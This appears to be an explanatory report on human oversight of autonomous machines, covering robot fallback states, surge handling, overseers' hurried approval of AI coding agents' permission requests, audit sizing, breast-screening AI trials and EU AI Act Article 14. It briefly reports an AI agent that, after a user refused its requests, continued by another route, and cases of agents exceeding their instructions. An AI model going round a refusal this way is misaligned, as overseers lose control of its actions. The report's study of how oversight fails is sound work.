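| Retreat | Goes to a safe place and waits there | The task goes undone | Safe places fill up and routes to them close |
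| Stop | Shuts off its motors until a person restarts it | Someone may have to go to it | The people who fetch robots get a backlog too |

Stopping is right when any movement could hurt someone, for example when a robot can no longer tell whether a person is in its path. It becomes dangerous when the machine occupies space that others need, as the cars did in front of the ambulance. Waiting can also use up the energy the machine needs to leave, as happened to Waymo's cars in July. The hazard may also persist while the machine stands still, for example when a leak continues while a robot waits for permission to close a valve.

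Smith argues that the engineering standard for automated driving should set a minimum for what counts as a safe fallback. On his reading, a car that keeps moving safely or reaches a safe condition while it waits for help is at level 4, where the system provides its own fallback. A car that only pauses in a traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3, which relies on a person to take over. Designers of other machines that stop and wait for help can likewise ask whether a competent person would choose to wait there.

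Smith also noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. If a car is blocked, answering its alert first may achieve nothing, even if it has the shortest deadline. The display should therefore show which machines each stopped machine is blocking, so that the operator can release them in the right order.

A retreat avoids many of these problems, but the robot has to start while it still has a safe route. At the plant, a robot could hold for two minutes and then drive to the nearest parking bay if nobody has answered. If it has no safe route, it should stop and turn the check into a handover. The designer also needs to count the bays, because a plant with room for ten parked robots cannot park 40.

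### Ways to handle a surge

The table applies four measures to the hour with 180 checks. It gives averages and assumes that the operators answer every alert that remains.

| Measure | Work left after the hour | Time to clear it | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78 minutes | 3.5 hours | Long waits or missed checks |
| Second operator after 15 minutes | 33 minutes | 24 minutes, with both still working | A trained person on call |
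| Fleet at half speed throughout | 9 minutes | 25 minutes, back at full speed | Half the hour's inspections |
| Pre-authorised answer for 120 checks | None | None | One wrong rule, applied 120 times |
| Service suspended after 15 minutes | None | None | No inspections for the rest of the hour |

A pre-authorised answer is a decision made before the surge, with the conditions for using it. For example, when several robots report glare in the same area, they could all log their readings as unverified and photograph the dials again an hour later. This takes almost none of the operator's time and works even if the radio link fails. Waymo's power-cut update similarly lets cars cross in conditions that used to prompt a request.

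But a pre-authorised answer works only for causes that someone foresaw. It should expire when the cause ends, and an operator should check a sample of the cases it settles. Like a group answer, it should not cover actions that are hard to reverse.

Extra staff can handle surprises, but they need working communications, which a blackout or an earthquake may cut. Smith raised this possibility for San Francisco before Waymo attributed the delays to a backlog. A company may also need staff on the streets, since remote workers cannot always move a stalled car.

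Without extra staff, the plant would have to cut its fleet to 17 robots for one operator to keep up with the surge. The hold default also leaves 17 running, but it stops the other 23 where they are, whereas a planned reduction can park them in their bays first.

Suspension is the surest way to stop a backlog from growing, but people tend to choose it late because it stops the whole service. During the bad hour, the plant's backlog grows by 78 seconds of work every minute. A robot at a blocked walkway can safely wait 20 minutes. After about 15 minutes, a new alert would wait that long, so the robots must already be parking by then.

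Koopman advises suspending service early, which conflicts with Waymo's aim of completing its passengers' trips. The company could have refused new trips as soon as the queue grew and let its cars finish the trips in progress. It would not have needed PG&E's forecasts to make that decision. At the plant, the equivalent rule would send robots to their bays after their current inspection whenever the predicted wait exceeded, say, ten minutes. The designer should let the software or the operator apply the rule without calling a manager.

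### Short queues and hurried approval

An operator can also get through the bad hour by checking less carefully. If each check takes 10 seconds instead of 40, the hour's alerts fill only 80% of the operator's time and no backlog forms. The operator's response times look excellent, although the operator may be missing many errors.

This kind of hurried approval is familiar from AI coding agents, which often ask before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%. Neither figure shows how carefully people read the requests, since a high approval rate may be correct if nearly all the commands are harmless.

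Anthropic also ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

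The result comes from the developer of the product that did better. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no data of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. The fall from 17% to 5% may also partly reflect differences between testers, if those who clicked fastest reached 50 requests most often. Still, the test measured missed dangers directly, unlike approval rates.

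At the plant, a catch rate of 13.6% would make most checks pointless. If a fifth of the robots' proposals are wrong, 30 careful checks an hour that catch 80% of errors stop 4.8 errors on average, while 180 hurried checks at the 13.6% rate stop 4.9. With the costs used to set the plant's thresholds, a check is worth offering only if operators catch more than one error in six, and the testers' average is lower. Gauge photographs may be easier to judge than computer commands, so the designer has to measure the catch rate for the actual task.

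*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that a system can become less safe by sending more approval requests. A reviewer who has approved 300 harmless actions may also approve a malicious one that a reviewer with only five requests would have caught. The safest number of requests is therefore lower than the maximum, even if the time spent reviewing is ignored.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, helps explain hurried approval. People also monitor a reliable system less closely, a related problem called complacency. Citing a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, Conklin and colleagues report that complacency gets worse when people have several tasks at once and when the automation's reliability stays constant. An operator with 40 usually reliable robots meets both conditions. However, the review covers automation in general and does not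 show how large the effect would be with a three-state signal.

Overloaded operators can also ignore alerts altogether instead of approving them without review. Which does more harm partly depends on what the robots do when an alert times out. If they proceed without an answer, ignoring an alert has the same effect as approving it. If they hold, each approval gets a robot moving again, which gives a tired operator a reason to click "approve".

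Badly designed approval requests make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do, with some reports involving both. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time. One had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route, so refusing can create more work for the reviewer than approving.

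*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition oversight saturation and warns that it can exist long before any visible failure. At the plant, the supervisor should suspect it if the operator checks proposals faster as the queue grows but rejects no more of them than before.

Anthropic responded by letting software make most of these decisions. An automated check blocks risky actions, and the agent then usually looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks the user. In an earlier evaluation, the check blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. The evaluation included only 52 such cases, so the miss rate is uncertain. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

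### Do agents wear down their overseers?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising AI agents damages the abilities it requires. They build on what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. As machines take over routine work, people get less practice and know less about the current situation, yet they still have to step in when something unusual happens. At the plant, an operator who hasn't read a gauge unaided for a year may judge a doubtful reading poorly.

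Mitchell and her co-authors also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's approval. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may favour systems that produce more output of that kind. That output would be even easier to approve without careful review, so the next version would learn from worse judgements.

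The evidence is uneven. Anthropic's test is consistent with the claim that attention declines within a session, although the doubts about who reached 50 requests still apply. Mitchell and her co-authors base their claim that skills decline over months mainly on studies of other kinds of AI use, such as essay writing, and on developers' own reports. They present the feedback loop as a risk and have not observed it in a deployed system.

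They also answer three objections, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks a person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to adjust in time. These differences may make adaptation harder, but they don't show that it will fail.

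Another objection is that better explanations and tools will solve the problem. The reply is that tools help, but a tired person may not read an explanation or may trust the system more because of it, and no display can replace breaks and shift changes. The third objection is that well-aligned systems, which reliably do what people intend, will no longer need supervision. The reply is that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that training on the approval of tired reviewers could make agents worse at supporting review.

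There is also some evidence that experienced users supervise differently rather than less. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that these users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. This shows that they stay involved, but not whether their interruptions catch the important errors. Anthropic's users also rejected 39% of the plans its agent presented, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many may have rejected plans out of preference rather than concern for safety, but the contrast suggests that people engage more when a request gives them a meaningful choice, which favours asking fewer, larger questions.

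Mitchell et al. propose several remedies that would suit the plant. Operators could rotate between the control desk and inspection rounds on foot, where they would read gauges themselves. Enforced breaks would limit fatigue, and managers could stop rewarding operators for the number of alerts they close. The software could also ask operators for their own reading before showing the robot's, so that the robot's reading does not influence them. If this adds ten seconds to each check, the 42-minute budget covers 28 checks an hour instead of 36.

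## Testing the system before and after it goes live

Short queues and quick answers at a control desk may come from a careful operator or from one who approves everything. To find out which, plant staff have to record whether the decisions in each confidence state turned out right and what the operator's answers changed.

### What to measure

| Measure | How to obtain it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
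| Act: share of decisions that are wrong | Check a random sample afterwards | The auditor may miss the same errors as the robot |
| Uncertain: share of checks that change the outcome | Compare each proposal with the final decision | Good proposals and careless approval both make it low |
| Defer: share of handovers that were needed | Record the robot's best option, hide it from the operator and judge it later | The operator's own decision may be a poor standard |
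| Response time at the 95th percentile | Time every alert from arrival to answer | Leaving out expired alerts makes it look shorter |
| Share of alerts that go unanswered | Count timeouts by state and by hour | A weekly figure can conceal one bad hour |
| Operator errors: wrong proposals accepted, right ones rejected | Insert cases with known answers | Operators may recognise them |

The 95th percentile is the time within which the operator answers 95% of alerts, and it can be much longer than the average. At 63% utilisation, the average wait at the plant is 110 seconds, but if the operator answers alerts in order of arrival, one in twenty waits more than seven and a half minutes.

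The share of checks that change the outcome is the easiest figure to misread, because it depends on both how often the robots are wrong and how often the operator catches their errors. A logged share of about 4% could mean that the robots' proposals are wrong 5% of the time and the operator catches 80% of the errors, or that the proposals are wrong 30% of the time and the operator catches only 13.6% of the errors, as Anthropic's testers did.

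Testers can tell these situations apart by inserting cases with known answers, as long as no robot carries out the operator's answer. The cases should include correct proposals as well as wrong ones, because an operator who rejects everything would score perfectly on wrong proposals alone. Lonkar proposes sorting reviews into four outcomes: the reviewer corrects a machine error, accepts a machine error, changes a correct output, or passes on a case that remains ambiguous.

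A handover can be reasonable even if the robot's best option was right, because the robot had little evidence for that option. But if its best option is right in most handovers, the lower threshold is probably too high.

### Why overall accuracy hides failures in the act state

Suppose the plant compares two versions of the robots' software on 1,200 decisions. Version A's error counts are the same as those from the hour that someone checked in full.

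| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong among 1,128 act decisions | 23 | 38 |
| Wrong among 60 uncertain proposals | 18 | 8 |
| Wrong among 12 best options in the defer state | 9 | 4 |
| Overall accuracy | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Errors left after the operator's work | About 27 | About 40 |

The last row assumes that checks catch 80% of errors and that the operator gets 2% of handovers wrong. Version B makes better proposals when it asks for help, but the operator would have corrected most of the errors it avoids there. It also makes more errors in the act state, where no one sees them in time to correct them. Overall accuracy weights both kinds of error equally.

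Even the error rate among act decisions is an average. If ten of those decisions each hour close valves, all ten could be wrong and the rate would rise by less than one percentage point. Lonkar proves that with any weighted average, a system can score higher overall while doing worse on the component that matters most. Lonkar's separate limits on critical errors guard against this, provided that the upper end of the statistical uncertainty range, not just the observed rate, is within those limits.

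### Four tests, in order

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | Errors and alert numbers at any pair of thresholds | How people answer the alerts, or what would have followed an action nobody took |
| Running alongside operators without effect | Errors and alert numbers in current conditions, and faults in the data links | How operators behave once their answers matter |
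| Simulated surges with real operators | Response times, timeouts and missed errors under load | Causes nobody thought to simulate, and habits that form over months |
| Limited release | Real use with real consequences | The load from a full fleet, and very rare errors |

Replay takes little effort, so a designer can try hundreds of threshold pairs on the same records and easily pick one that suits them by luck. The designer should choose the thresholds on one set of cases and test them once on another. All the pictures of one gauge should go in the same set, because near-identical pictures in both sets make the test too easy. Replay is also weaker for robots than for documents. If a robot went left around an obstacle, the records contain no pictures of what it would have met on the right.

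Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) show the value of adding a silent run in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. They put Google's screening software through the first two tests in Britain's National Health Service. The replay used mammograms (breast X-rays) from 115,973 women screened in 2015 and 2016. At the chosen thresholds, the software would have recalled 6.5% of the women for further tests, while the first human reader recalled 5.5%.

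Kelly and colleagues then ran the software silently on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites. At first it would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other. After about two weeks they made the threshold stricter, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The software ranked cases equally well in both tests, with an AUROC of 0.98, but the old threshold did not suit the new images.

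The replay had already shown a sign of this, with a recall rate of 10.9% on a newer model of scanner, compared with 6.3% on an older one from the same manufacturer. Breaking a replay down by equipment may therefore reveal some shifts early. The silent run included only 73 cancers found at screening, too few for a firm comparison of detection rates.

Neither test involves an operator under pressure. To test that, the plant can recreate the hour with 180 checks and 12 handovers, using inserted proposals that are wrong at a known rate. An operator who takes handovers first and works at the normal pace has time for about 63 checks in that hour. If a fifth of the proposals are wrong, only about 13 of those checks will involve a wrong proposal, so the plant needs to run several surges with several operators to get a usable catch rate. The exercise should also test whether the second operator arrives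 in time and whether the robots reach their parking bays. Operators who know they are in an exercise may be unusually alert, so a poor result is more informative than a good one.

A limited release might start with five robots, working in daylight and taking only actions that are easy to reverse. Lonkar recommends widening the scope in steps, keeping the last approved version ready to restore, and treating any change to the model, the image processing or a threshold as a new version that needs testing. Five robots raise only about five alerts an hour, so this stage provides almost no evidence about the workload from 40 robots. But they make only about 145 act decisions an hour, so two auditors can check every one.

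### How many act decisions to audit

An audit estimates how often the robots are wrong without asking for help. If an audit of 3,000 independent decisions finds no errors, the true error rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. This is because the chance of finding no errors in *n* decisions is (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the true error rate. For 3,000 decisions, that chance is 5% when *p* is 0.0998%, and lower when *p* is higher. When an audit finds no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is approximately 3 ÷ *n*.

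When the operator is at 63% utilisation, the robots make 1,158 act decisions an hour. Auditing 1% of them means about 11.6 audits an hour, so 3,000 audits take about 260 hours, or six and a half 40-hour weeks. At 40 seconds each, the audits add almost eight minutes of work an hour and raise the operator's utilisation to 76%, above the planning limit of 70%.

Audits have no deadline, so they can wait until the operator has no alerts to handle. If the operator takes audits and alerts in order of arrival, the average wait for all cases rises from 110 to 191 seconds. If alerts always go first, they wait 124 seconds on average. Another employee could also do the whole audit in about 33 hours of work. In either case, the software should draw the sample from all hours and store it, because auditing only quiet hours would leave out the conditions in which robots are most likely to fail.

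The plant as a whole would not pass such an audit. With errors in 2% of act decisions, a sample of 3,000 would contain about 60 errors, and the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1.5% to 2.6%. The 0.1% limit makes more sense for a critical class such as closing valves. But if robots close ten valves an hour, a 1% sample would take 30,000 hours to reach 3,000 cases. The plant should check every valve decision instead, which would yield 3,000 cases in 300 hours. Any estimate for the whole fleet then has to correct for the extra valve cases.

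A clean audit can overstate the evidence in other ways:

- One error in 3,000 raises the upper limit from 0.10% to 0.16%. The plant can't discard that sample and start again until it gets a clean one.
- Similar decisions count for less. If the 3,000 readings fall into 300 groups of ten almost identical pictures, the evidence is closer to 300 independent cases and the limit is about 1%.
- Auditors miss errors too. If they catch 80%, the limit is about 0.125%. At the catch rate of Anthropic's testers it would be about 0.73%.

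Glare that causes the robot to misread a gauge may also mislead an auditor who sees only the robot's photograph, so someone should also read some of the gauges in person.

After launch, continued sampling is more useful for detecting change than for proving a very low error rate. An eight-hour shift yields about 93 audited decisions, of which about two are wrong in normal conditions. In the frosty week, when the error rate reached 10.5%, about ten would be wrong. Signals such as a change in image quality can prompt an extra audit sooner, but they don't measure how many decisions are wrong.

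### Outcomes from breast screening

Large studies of breast screening have tested software that sorts cases into bands, and they report patient outcomes. The software triages images rather than controlling a machine. A mammogram does not change while it waits, and readers have time. In Kelly and colleagues' silent run, the first human reading typically came about two days after the X-ray. The studies can show whether sorting directs human attention to the right images, but they don't test response windows, holding positions or surges.

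In Germany, two radiologists normally read each breast-screening examination independently. If either finds something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposed using two thresholds to divide examinations into three bands. The software clears examinations it classifies as normal with high confidence, flags those it classifies as suspicious with high confidence, and leaves those in between unclassified for the radiologist to read. The payment filter uses the same arrangement, with automatic decisions in the top and bottom bands.

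Leibig and colleagues tested their system by replaying past screening examinations. On 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two sites that had not supplied training data, the software alone was less accurate than the average radiologist. Combining the two raised the radiologist's sensitivity (the share of cancers found) by 2.6 percentage points and specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) by 1.0 point. The software correctly cleared 63% of examinations. The replay assumed that radiologists accepted every confident machine decision. It also included only cancers that the original screening had found, so it could not measure how many cancers missed by both readers the software would have caught.

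Two later studies used banding in practice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study that used a successor to Leibig's software. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial.

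| | PRAIM | MASAI |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Observational; radiologists chose when to use the software | Randomised |
| Women analysed | 461,818 | 105,915 |
| Comparison | Two readers without AI | Two readers without AI |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, with and without AI | 6.7 and 5.7 | 6.4 and 5.0 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women, with and without AI | 37.4 and 38.3 | 22 and 20 (interim analysis) |
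| Reading workload | No direct comparison | 44% lower |

The MASAI detection and workload figures come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. The recall figures come from *Augmentation or erosion?* and cover the first 80,033 participants.

In PRAIM, the software classified 56.7% of examinations as normal and 1.5% as suspicious. Radiologists still read every examination, and they could see the normal tag in their worklist. The alert for suspicious examinations was a safety net that appeared only if the radiologist had already read the images and found nothing. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of the 2,233 examinations where the alert appeared (48%), and 204 of the women turned out to have cancer.

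That is the best evidence that one of the bands improved decisions. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the other reader may have flagged some of them independently. The alert also marked the suspicious region, so the benefit comes from the band and the mark together.

The overall comparison in PRAIM is less secure. Some radiologists read the examinations tagged normal with the AI software, then switched to their usual software for the difficult ones, partly because the usual software had better tools for comparing images. The researchers had not anticipated this and had to replace their planned analysis with one that adjusted for which radiologists read which examinations. Before the adjustment, the AI group had 44.5 recalls per 1,000, against 38.4 in the comparison group. After it, the AI group had slightly fewer recalls, and the difference was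 not statistically significant.

The adjusted rise in detection was 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that does not always progress, so some women may have received unnecessary treatment.

PRAIM's workload figure is hypothetical. If nobody had read the examinations tagged normal, readings would have fallen by 56.7%, and modelled detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. In the study, radiologists did read them, taking 39 seconds on average compared with 67 for the rest, but this may be because normal images are easier to read. They also found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged normal in the AI group. This is the minimum number of cancers wrongly tagged normal, because women who were not recalled had no further tests at the time.

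MASAI used its bands to decide how many radiologists read each examination. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations with risk scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* explains that the software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. The reduction in workload can be credited to the banding, because most examinations needed one reader instead of two. The effects of the banding and the marks on detection can't be separated, because the trial used both together.

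MASAI also followed women for cancers that appeared after a clear screening result. These interval cancers are a delayed measure of what screening missed, much like the errors an audit finds among act decisions. Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial met its goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more but did not establish a decrease. Sensitivity was higher with AI (80.5% against 73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

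At least one person read every examination in both studies, so neither measured the results of letting the software decide alone when it is confident. A proposal closer to the robots' scheme separates the software's uncertainty from its estimate of cancer risk. Two radiologists read the uncertain examinations and the software decides the rest, according to an RSNA press release. Allegretto reports in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that this cut radiologists' workload by 38% without changing recall or detection rates.

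### The probability of intervening in time

A radiologist who takes an extra hour can still recall the patient, but a robot may have closed the valve by then. For machines that act quickly, Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, propose measuring the probability that a qualified person could have overridden an action before a time limit. Their subject is software that defends computer networks, for instance by isolating a server or locking accounts. They write the probability as

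*P*int(*s*, *t*) = Pr(qualified override within *τ* | *s*, *t*)

Here *s* is the system's current level of authority, *t* is the time and *τ* is the limit. An auditor would estimate it from records of when staff acknowledged alerts, whether the override channel was working and whether someone qualified was on call. The proposal would let the auditor use these records to check the claim that "a human can intervene".

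Suppose a valve check at the plant must be finished within two minutes and takes 40 seconds, so the operator must start within 80 seconds. At 63% utilisation, an operator who handles alerts in order of arrival starts in time for just over 60% of them. If a qualified operator is at the desk 95% of the time and the radio link works 99% of the time, and these are independent, the probability of an answer in time is about 58%, even though the desk would pass a test that looked only at the average wait.

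Kang and colleagues suggest passing a system if the 95th percentile of the override time is within the limit. This amounts to requiring at least a 95% probability of an override within the limit, provided that unanswered alerts count as late. For actions with serious consequences, Kang and colleagues also require two people's approval and regular override drills. By the audit formula, 59 successful drills without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the probability is at least 95%. The drills should cover nights and surges, because the average can be good even if nobody could have answered during some hours.

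Kang and colleagues apply the framework to two invented incidents. In one, clock drift during maintenance causes many valid logins to fail, and the software misclassifies the failures as an attack and locks everyone out. People hear of the problem only after the lockout, so the system fails the test of human control. Kang and colleagues describe these results as illustrations and the pass marks as adjustable defaults. They have not tested the framework in a working security centre.

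The probability also covers only whether an operator answers in time, and a timely answer can still be wrong. If checks catch 80% of errors, the chance that the plant's operator stops a wrong valve proposal in time is about 46%. In the act state, no alert tells anyone to intervene, so response times for alerts are of little use in estimating the chance of catching a confident error. Estimating that chance requires separate drills in which a robot does something wrong without asking.

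### What Article 14 asks and when it applies

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design systems it classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively during use, according to the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider may build them into the system, specify them for the organisation that uses it, or do both. Whether the plant's robots count as high-risk depends on what they are used for.

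As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

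For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. There are exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

A three-state signal could help meet several of these duties, but Article 14 does not require one. It also does not set a response time, a maximum number of alerts or a minimum catch rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is difficult to set clear standards for when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise automation bias. Inserted errors would show whether operators resist automation bias, while training records would show only that they had heard of it. Similarly, a test of the stop button should check whether the robot comes to rest in a safe place.

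The duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The law took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates: 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.
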